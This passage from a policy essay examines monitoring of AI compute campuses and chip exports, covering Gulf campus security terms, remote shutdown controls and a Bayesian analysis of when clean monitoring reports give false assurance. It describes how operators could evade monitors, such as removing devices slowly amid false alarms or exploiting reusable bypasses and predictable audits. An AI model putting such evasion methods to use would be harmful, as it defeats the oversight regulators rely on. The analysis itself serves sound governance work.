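The gap was still open that September, when Grossi said the agency would have to establish how complete and accurate the stored data was, and that considerable challenges would remain even then, The Jewish Press (2022) reported. After US and Israeli airstrikes in June 2025, inspectors lost access to the damaged enrichment sites. By November they could no longer confirm the size or enrichment level of Iran's uranium stockpile, according to The Washington Times (2025). The airstrikes and the lack of access caused that later loss, so it can't all be attributed to the missing cameras.

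In both cases, monitoring detected the breach very well but did not prevent it. Server monitors would probably do the same, but leave less time to respond. North Korea expected to need one to two months to restart its reactor, while a captured campus with unbound controls might be training a model within days.

Iran's sealed data is another reason to send logs abroad, because a host country can withhold any records kept there. If logs were sent every hour, the verifier would lose at most an hour of records in a seizure.

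### Current terms for the Gulf campuses

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building some of the largest US-linked AI sites outside the United States. No public evidence suggests that either plans to seize one, but their agreements show which controls governments have negotiated.

The largest is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presents as part of a new technology framework between the two governments. It will include Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. The Emirati company G42 is leading construction, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, according to Verdict's *G42 and partners to build 1GW Stargate AI data centre*. A shipment of advanced US chips arrived in the UAE in May 2026, with more to follow, according to Almheiri's *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships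 Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (2026).

The security terms rely mainly on people and monitoring:

- US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington would authorize advanced data centers abroad only if US-approved operators and cloud providers ran them, The National (2025) reported.
- Approved Emirati organizations must follow physical and cybersecurity rules, with regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, calls this a "Regulated Technology Environment."
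- G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and watches for changes in computing activity that might suggest a customer is training a very large model, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.
- Washington allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 accelerators each. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes this conditional on security and reporting.

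G42 has also agreed to build a "common operating picture" to show US officials where its American chips are and who is using them. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a pilot that tracks every workload cryptographically in real time. It is unclear how much of this exists. The US State Department said in spring 2026 that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). But Almheiri wrote in July as if it were already working.

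Such a system could be good at catching a forbidden customer. It offers less assurance against coercion by the host government, because G42's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. OpenAI and Oracle's role at Stargate helps, since the UAE would have to pressure American companies or their local staff. But none of these terms would stop a server from running after a seizure.

The UAE has an expiring permission, but it is a legal one. In July 2026, the US government let G42 and its subsidiary Core42 receive advanced chips without individual licences. This approval expires on April 6, 2027, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). If the two companies have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to US companies, according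 to a Bloomberg report described in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

The deadline gives the US government leverage over future deliveries, but the chips already in Abu Dhabi will keep working on April 7. The same rule lets UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced chips without a licence. US export law might therefore provide only weak grounds for objecting if the UAE government took over a campus, although a seizure would presumably break the agreements behind the project.

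### Parts, software and sanctions

Suppliers and foreign governments can also punish a seizure without touching the servers. They can refuse to supply spare parts, but this works slowly. If 5% of 100,000 accelerators failed each year and nobody could repair or replace them, about 81,000 would still work after four years. The captor could also take parts from broken servers, or hire a workshop like those that already repair restricted NVIDIA chips in China. Shortages of other equipment may be more of a problem for the captor, since a missing pump or power component could stop a whole row of servers.

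Withholding software updates would also work slowly. Installed drivers keep working without updates, so the captor could run the same versions for years, although security flaws would accumulate and newer models might eventually need newer software. The effect would be much quicker if the campus depended on management software running abroad, because the operator could close the account, but a prudent host would ask for a local copy before the campus opened.

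Sanctions and the loss of future chips are probably the strongest deterrent to peacetime nationalization. An open breach is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the penalty plus the cost of getting around the controls. TNW reports that the UAE's partnership permits up to 500,000 of NVIDIA's latest chips a year, five times as many as a 100,000-accelerator campus holds. The host would have to pay for those chips, so it would lose only their value above the purchase price. But the gain may also be small if a local company already owns the seized chips, because the state would mostly gain freedom from restrictions on their use.

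This deterrent could weaken as the campuses grow. Brookings warns that host states may gain leverage over the United States if much of the American AI industry depends on sites that are expensive to relocate. Washington might hesitate to punish a country that could retaliate by switching off American companies' servers.

Sanctions are much less likely to deter an enemy in wartime, which may already be under heavy sanctions and expects worse. They work against secret coercion only if someone finds out about it.

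### Would states refuse the hardware?

A foreign shutdown control might keep a state from buying the hardware at all. This objection gained some support in the summer of 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether its H20 accelerators had backdoors, according to PC Gamer. The regulator was concerned about possible "tracking and positioning" features, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

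NVIDIA denied that its GPUs have backdoors or kill switches and argued against adding them. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which the company published in English and Chinese, lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the equipment that uses its GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware, the company argues that built-in controls are permanent flaws that hackers and hostile governments could exploit.

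The security argument against a secret switch in every GPU is strong, but it applies less well to a disclosed, removable control on one AI campus. Such a control would not affect hospital scanners, and the operator could replace it if researchers found a flaw. Requiring signatures from several authorizers would also make it harder to keep a captured campus running with one stolen key. But a campus-wide control would still be a tempting target, and a single bug in it could stop 100,000 accelerators at once.

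The Gulf agreements suggest that some states will accept a good deal of foreign oversight in return for chips. G42 removed its Huawei equipment, gave Microsoft a board seat and agreed to let Washington monitor its clusters. However, monitoring is easier to accept than a remote shutdown mechanism. The UAE also has close defense ties with the United States, while China has its own chipmakers and good reason to expect that Washington would use any shutdown mechanism it controlled.

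A host state can also object to such a control without planning to seize anything. The UAE wants AI agents to run half of its federal government's operations within two years, according to Almheiri. A foreign government that could stop those agents could threaten to do so in a trade dispute. The supplier could promise to use the control only after a seizure, but the host would have to rely on that promise in a crisis where trust had broken down.

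Leaving controls out may not remove suspicion of them, since China questioned NVIDIA about features that the company says do not exist. A published design that the host could inspect might ease that suspicion more than another denial, but it would also give the host's engineers a good idea of how to remove the controls.

Key erasure may be the easiest control to agree on. It protects the developer's model, leaves the host's hardware intact and does not give a foreign government a way to stop public services that run on other models. Controls that stop the computing itself seem more realistic where the supplier still owns the servers and the host only rents out the land and power.

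## When a clean report gives false assurance

A clean report from a monitored server is evidence of compliance only if a compliant operator is more likely to produce it than a violator is. If a violator could produce the same report just as easily, it is not evidence of compliance, however securely the device signs it. A regulator has false assurance when it is more confident in compliance than the difference in likelihood justifies.

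### How much a clean report should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns this definition into a number. If V means that the operator is violating the rules and C means that the report is clean, then:

P(V | C) = P(C | V)P(V) / [P(C | V)P(V) + P(C | not V)P(not V)]

Suppose 5% of operators are violating the rules, and an honest operator reports clean 98% of the time, with faults spoiling the other 2%. If a violator manages a clean report only 10% of the time, the chance that an operator with a clean report is a violator is:

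(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.95) = 0.005 / 0.936 ≈ 0.5%

If a violator can report clean 95% of the time, the probability that an operator with a clean report is a violator is 0.0475 / 0.9785, or about 4.9%. That is barely below the 5% rate among all operators, so the regulator learns almost nothing from the report. The table applies the same figures to 1,000 operators, 50 of them violators.

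| How often a violator reports clean | Honest operators with clean reports | Violators with clean reports | Chance that a clean report comes from a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 931 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 931 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 95% | 931 | 47 or 48 | 4.9% |

If a regulator believes the first row but the last row is true, the regulator will expect five violators among the clean reports when there are nearly ten times as many.

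Reducing false alarms barely makes a clean report more trustworthy. If honest operators reported clean 100% of the time instead of 98%, the share of clean reports that come from violators would fall only from 4.9% to 4.8%. A vendor's advertised false-alarm rate, however low, therefore matters less than how often violators get through, which is much harder to measure.

A report can also be good evidence about one question and useless for another. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server. The GPU could be running cloud services for a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. An accurate location report is equally likely in both cases, so it does not change the probability of forbidden use.

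### When only honest operators volunteer

Operators who agree to monitoring are probably more honest than those who refuse. If 400 of the 1,000 operators volunteered and only two of them were violators, the violation rate would be 0.5% among volunteers and 8% among the other 600, even if the device did nothing. A regulator who saw a year of clean reports from the volunteers could easily credit the device and conclude that the whole industry was behaving well. This is a reason to discount the record of any opt-in scheme, including NVIDIA's fleet software before the company decided to require it at some cloud operators.

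Refusing to volunteer can become evidence of a violation, but only if nearly all honest operators join. If 855 of the 950 honest operators volunteered along with the same two violators, about a third of the refusers would be violators, and the regulator would know where to look first. But honest operators with confidential customers may have good reasons to stay out, and the more of them that do, the weaker the evidence from a refusal.

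### When one flaw defeats every copy

If each monitoring device has an independent 90% chance of exposing tampering, an owner who has to tamper with 1,000 servers has almost no chance of going undetected. But identical devices share their flaws, including any in their firmware. If the 90% means that the verifier is 90% sure nobody has a reusable bypass, the owner has a 10% chance of getting away with tampering on all 1,000 servers at once.

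More clean reports add little assurance if violators may have a bypass that works every time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they do, and that without one, each monthly report has a 10% chance of missing the violation. One clean report then lowers the probability of violation from 5% to about 1.5%. Twelve in a row lower it only to about 1%, because a violator who produced twelve clean reports almost certainly has the bypass. A regulator who treated the reports as independent, each with a 10% chance of missing a violation, would put the probability below one in a trillion.

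Certification can spread one mistake across a whole market. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls on chips, certify secure chips with one approval for every identical chip. This makes administrative sense because approving each shipment separately has proved cumbersome. To address the risk of a mistaken approval, Burga's draft rule suggests that circumvention should take time or money in proportion to the number of chips. It would also require exporters to report successful tampering immediately and allow BIS to revoke the certificate. Revocation would stop future exports but would not affect chips already abroad.

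### When the testers are weaker than the adversary

The estimate that a violator reports clean 10% of the time usually comes from tests. If testers try 29 different attacks and the device catches every one, that is decent support for a figure of 10% or less, because a device that caught only 90% of such attacks would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 29 (0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%).

A clean result applies only to attackers like the testers. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, for example, did far worse on their hardest disguise than on ordinary jobs, and a state laboratory would presumably find harder disguises. A test against graduate students with a week and a borrowed server covers only the first row of the table, and a policy aimed at states may need evidence for the last row.

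### Thirteen alerts a day

False alarms can hide a real violation even when the device detects it. If 0.1% of monitoring devices fail each day on a campus with 12,500 servers, the verifier gets 12 or 13 alerts a day, or about 4,600 a year, even if no one cheats. Investigating each alert for two hours would take 25 hours of work a day.

Suppose the owner removes one device a day. The average rises from 12.5 alerts a day to 13.5, which nobody would notice, because the daily number would normally vary between about 5 and 20. After a year, the owner has 365 unmonitored servers with 2,920 accelerators. The extra alerts might show up in the annual total, but only if the verifier knew the normal fault rate to within about 8%. An investigator who has found nothing but dead cards for three months will probably start closing alerts without checking them.

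*AI Compute Governance*, a forum post on location checks, attributes false positives to network congestion, which repeat checks can usually rule out. Repeat checks will not distinguish a dead card from a missing one, so the verifier could ask for the old card back. An owner who had moved it to a spare machine would have trouble returning it while keeping it in use.

The verifier also has to choose which mistakes to tolerate. Burga's draft rule would have location checks focus on avoiding false negatives, in which a chip is in a restricted region but does not appear to be. That is the right priority for catching smuggling, but it means more false alarms for an agency with few people to investigate them.

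### Exchanging monitoring for looser export rules

False assurance does the most harm when a government gives something up in return for the report. US policy has come close to this exchange several times. The subtitle of *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper by Kulp and Gonzales, gives its aim as technical solutions that would "exempt" chips otherwise subject to export controls. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 promised access to large clusters for destinations willing to accept security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration never enforced that rule, and BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

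Burga, a fellow at the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, makes the most detailed case for setting higher export limits for more secure chips. Under the 2025 rules, a company in a partly restricted country could receive up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. Burga would cut this to 200 in countries with a high risk of diversion, but keep the 1,700 for certified chips. Chip designers would then have a commercial reason to develop better security. Burga would not extend the offer to China or Russia, because Burga thinks a motivated state might defeat any of the mechanisms.

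Burga argues that little could go wrong, because even if the certified chips proved easy to tamper with, the controls would be no looser than before. That is true relative to the old cap, but a bad certificate could let smugglers buy far more chips than they could under a cap of 200 for everyone. Burga notes that a smuggler can set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars. Ten such companies could buy 2,000 uncertified chips a year, or 17,000 certified ones.

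The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) could also lead to looser export rules. Its original text describes "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries as expected benefits of better smuggling detection. The bill would require the Commerce Department to report within a year on how susceptible the security mechanisms are to tampering and what it would cost to defeat them at scale. Recommendations on loosening the rules would follow a year later. That order is sensible, provided the department does the first report properly.

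A draft rule from early 2026 relied more directly on software that a buyer with control of the servers might well be able to remove. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could avoid a licence if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer agreed to run software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the rule could help reduce diversion, but he criticized its licence requirements as too broad and worried that the administration wanted leverage over allies. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft that March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

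In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of the H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In return, exporters must certify several things, including that the buyer screens remote users, and an independent US laboratory must test the processing performance, memory and bandwidth of a sample from each batch before shipment. The test is a reasonable way to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows. But the same chips would pass whether the buyer planned to obey the rules or break them. Passing is therefore no evidence about later misuse, and counting "independent third-party testing" as a safeguard against diversion gives false assurance.

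### What supporters and critics argue

Supporters say better information would let the government restrict fewer people. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that accurate location reports could support better-targeted export controls and spare honest owners some paperwork, since owners could show that their chips had not gone to restricted buyers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks would let US companies export more without enabling diversion.

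Some supporters of tracking do not want the exchange. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* backs the bill but argues that tracking does not reduce the need for strong export controls. This position seems safer until someone has tested the mechanisms against capable smugglers.

Critics doubt the checks themselves. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that mandatory location features could make the chips less secure. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal experience, objects that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 accepts "periodic" on-site audits as one of several options and does not require them to be random. A violator who knew the audit date could prepare and would then pass almost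 as often as an honest owner, as in the last row of the table. The audit option serves data centers that are deliberately offline and so cannot answer pings.

### Weak evidence can still direct inspectors

The best counterargument is that BIS can't inspect everyone, so even a poor signal may be better than guessing. As of July 2026, the agency had a small budget and outdated technology, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, and the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 would not close the gap. The paper recommends starting with location checks and following up with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that the goal of enforcement is to disrupt large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling would be impossible.

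The arithmetic supports this view. Suppose the agency can make 64 inspections a year among the same 1,000 operators, and an inspection always finds a violation if there is one. That second assumption is optimistic, given the dummy servers alleged in the Supermicro case.

| How often a violator reports clean | Operators with alarms | Violators found if spare visits go to random clean sites | Violators found if inspectors visit only alarms |
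|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | None | 3.2 | None |
| 95% | 21.5 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 44 | 25.5 | 25 |
| 10% | 64 | 45 | 45 |

With a control that misses half of all violators, the agency would find eight times as many as with random visits alone. Even the nearly useless control would help slightly. But if the agency skipped sites with clean reports, it would find only 2.5 violators a year with the nearly useless control, fewer than the 3.2 it would find with 64 random visits and no monitoring.

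Burga suggests that BIS could concentrate on chips that go silent rather than those that keep sending consistent location data. That would work if faking locations at scale is as difficult as Burga expects. But if smugglers can extract the chips' keys, as Tee and Happel warn, this approach would miss the most capable smugglers. Some random visits to sites that report clean are therefore worth keeping. They are also the only routine way to find out how often violators report clean. If those visits kept finding violators at about the original 5% rate, BIS would know that its monitoring was achieving very little.

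### What an assurance claim should state

A claim about monitoring is defensible if a reader can work out roughly which row of the table applies. The claim has to cover five things:

- The adversary, with their access and budget. The same device might catch 90% of cheating customers and 5% of cheating owners.
- The hardware covered, and how anyone knows that the list is complete.
- The period, including when the claim expires. A new bypass can make last year's tests worthless.
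- The tests passed, with the number of attempts and who made them. For export controls, the estimate of circumvention costs in the Senate bill would be a useful addition.
- The response to silence. If nobody follows up a missing report, a violator can simply unplug the device.

A campus operator might want to announce: "Our tamper-proof monitoring guarantees that nobody is training frontier models here." With invented figures, a defensible version would be:

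> From January 1 to March 31, 2027, monitoring devices on the 12,500 servers in our inventory detected no undeclared training job that used more than 1,000 accelerators for over 24 hours. This claim concerns customers who control their own software but not our hardware. It does not cover our management, our technicians or any server missing from the inventory, which an outside auditor last compared with purchase records in December. Independent testers with a customer's access and a budget of $100,000 tried 29 ways to disguise such a job, and the devices flagged all of them. Devices stopped reporting 1,131 times. The verifier's staff visited each server within 48 hours, found a fault in 1,122 cases and could not explain the other nine. We count those servers as unmonitored during the gaps. This claim expires on June 30, 2027, or earlier if anyone demonstrates a bypass.

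This version would probably be worse marketing for the operator, but a regulator could use it. It might justify fewer audits of the campus's customers, but it gives no reason to inspect the owner any less.
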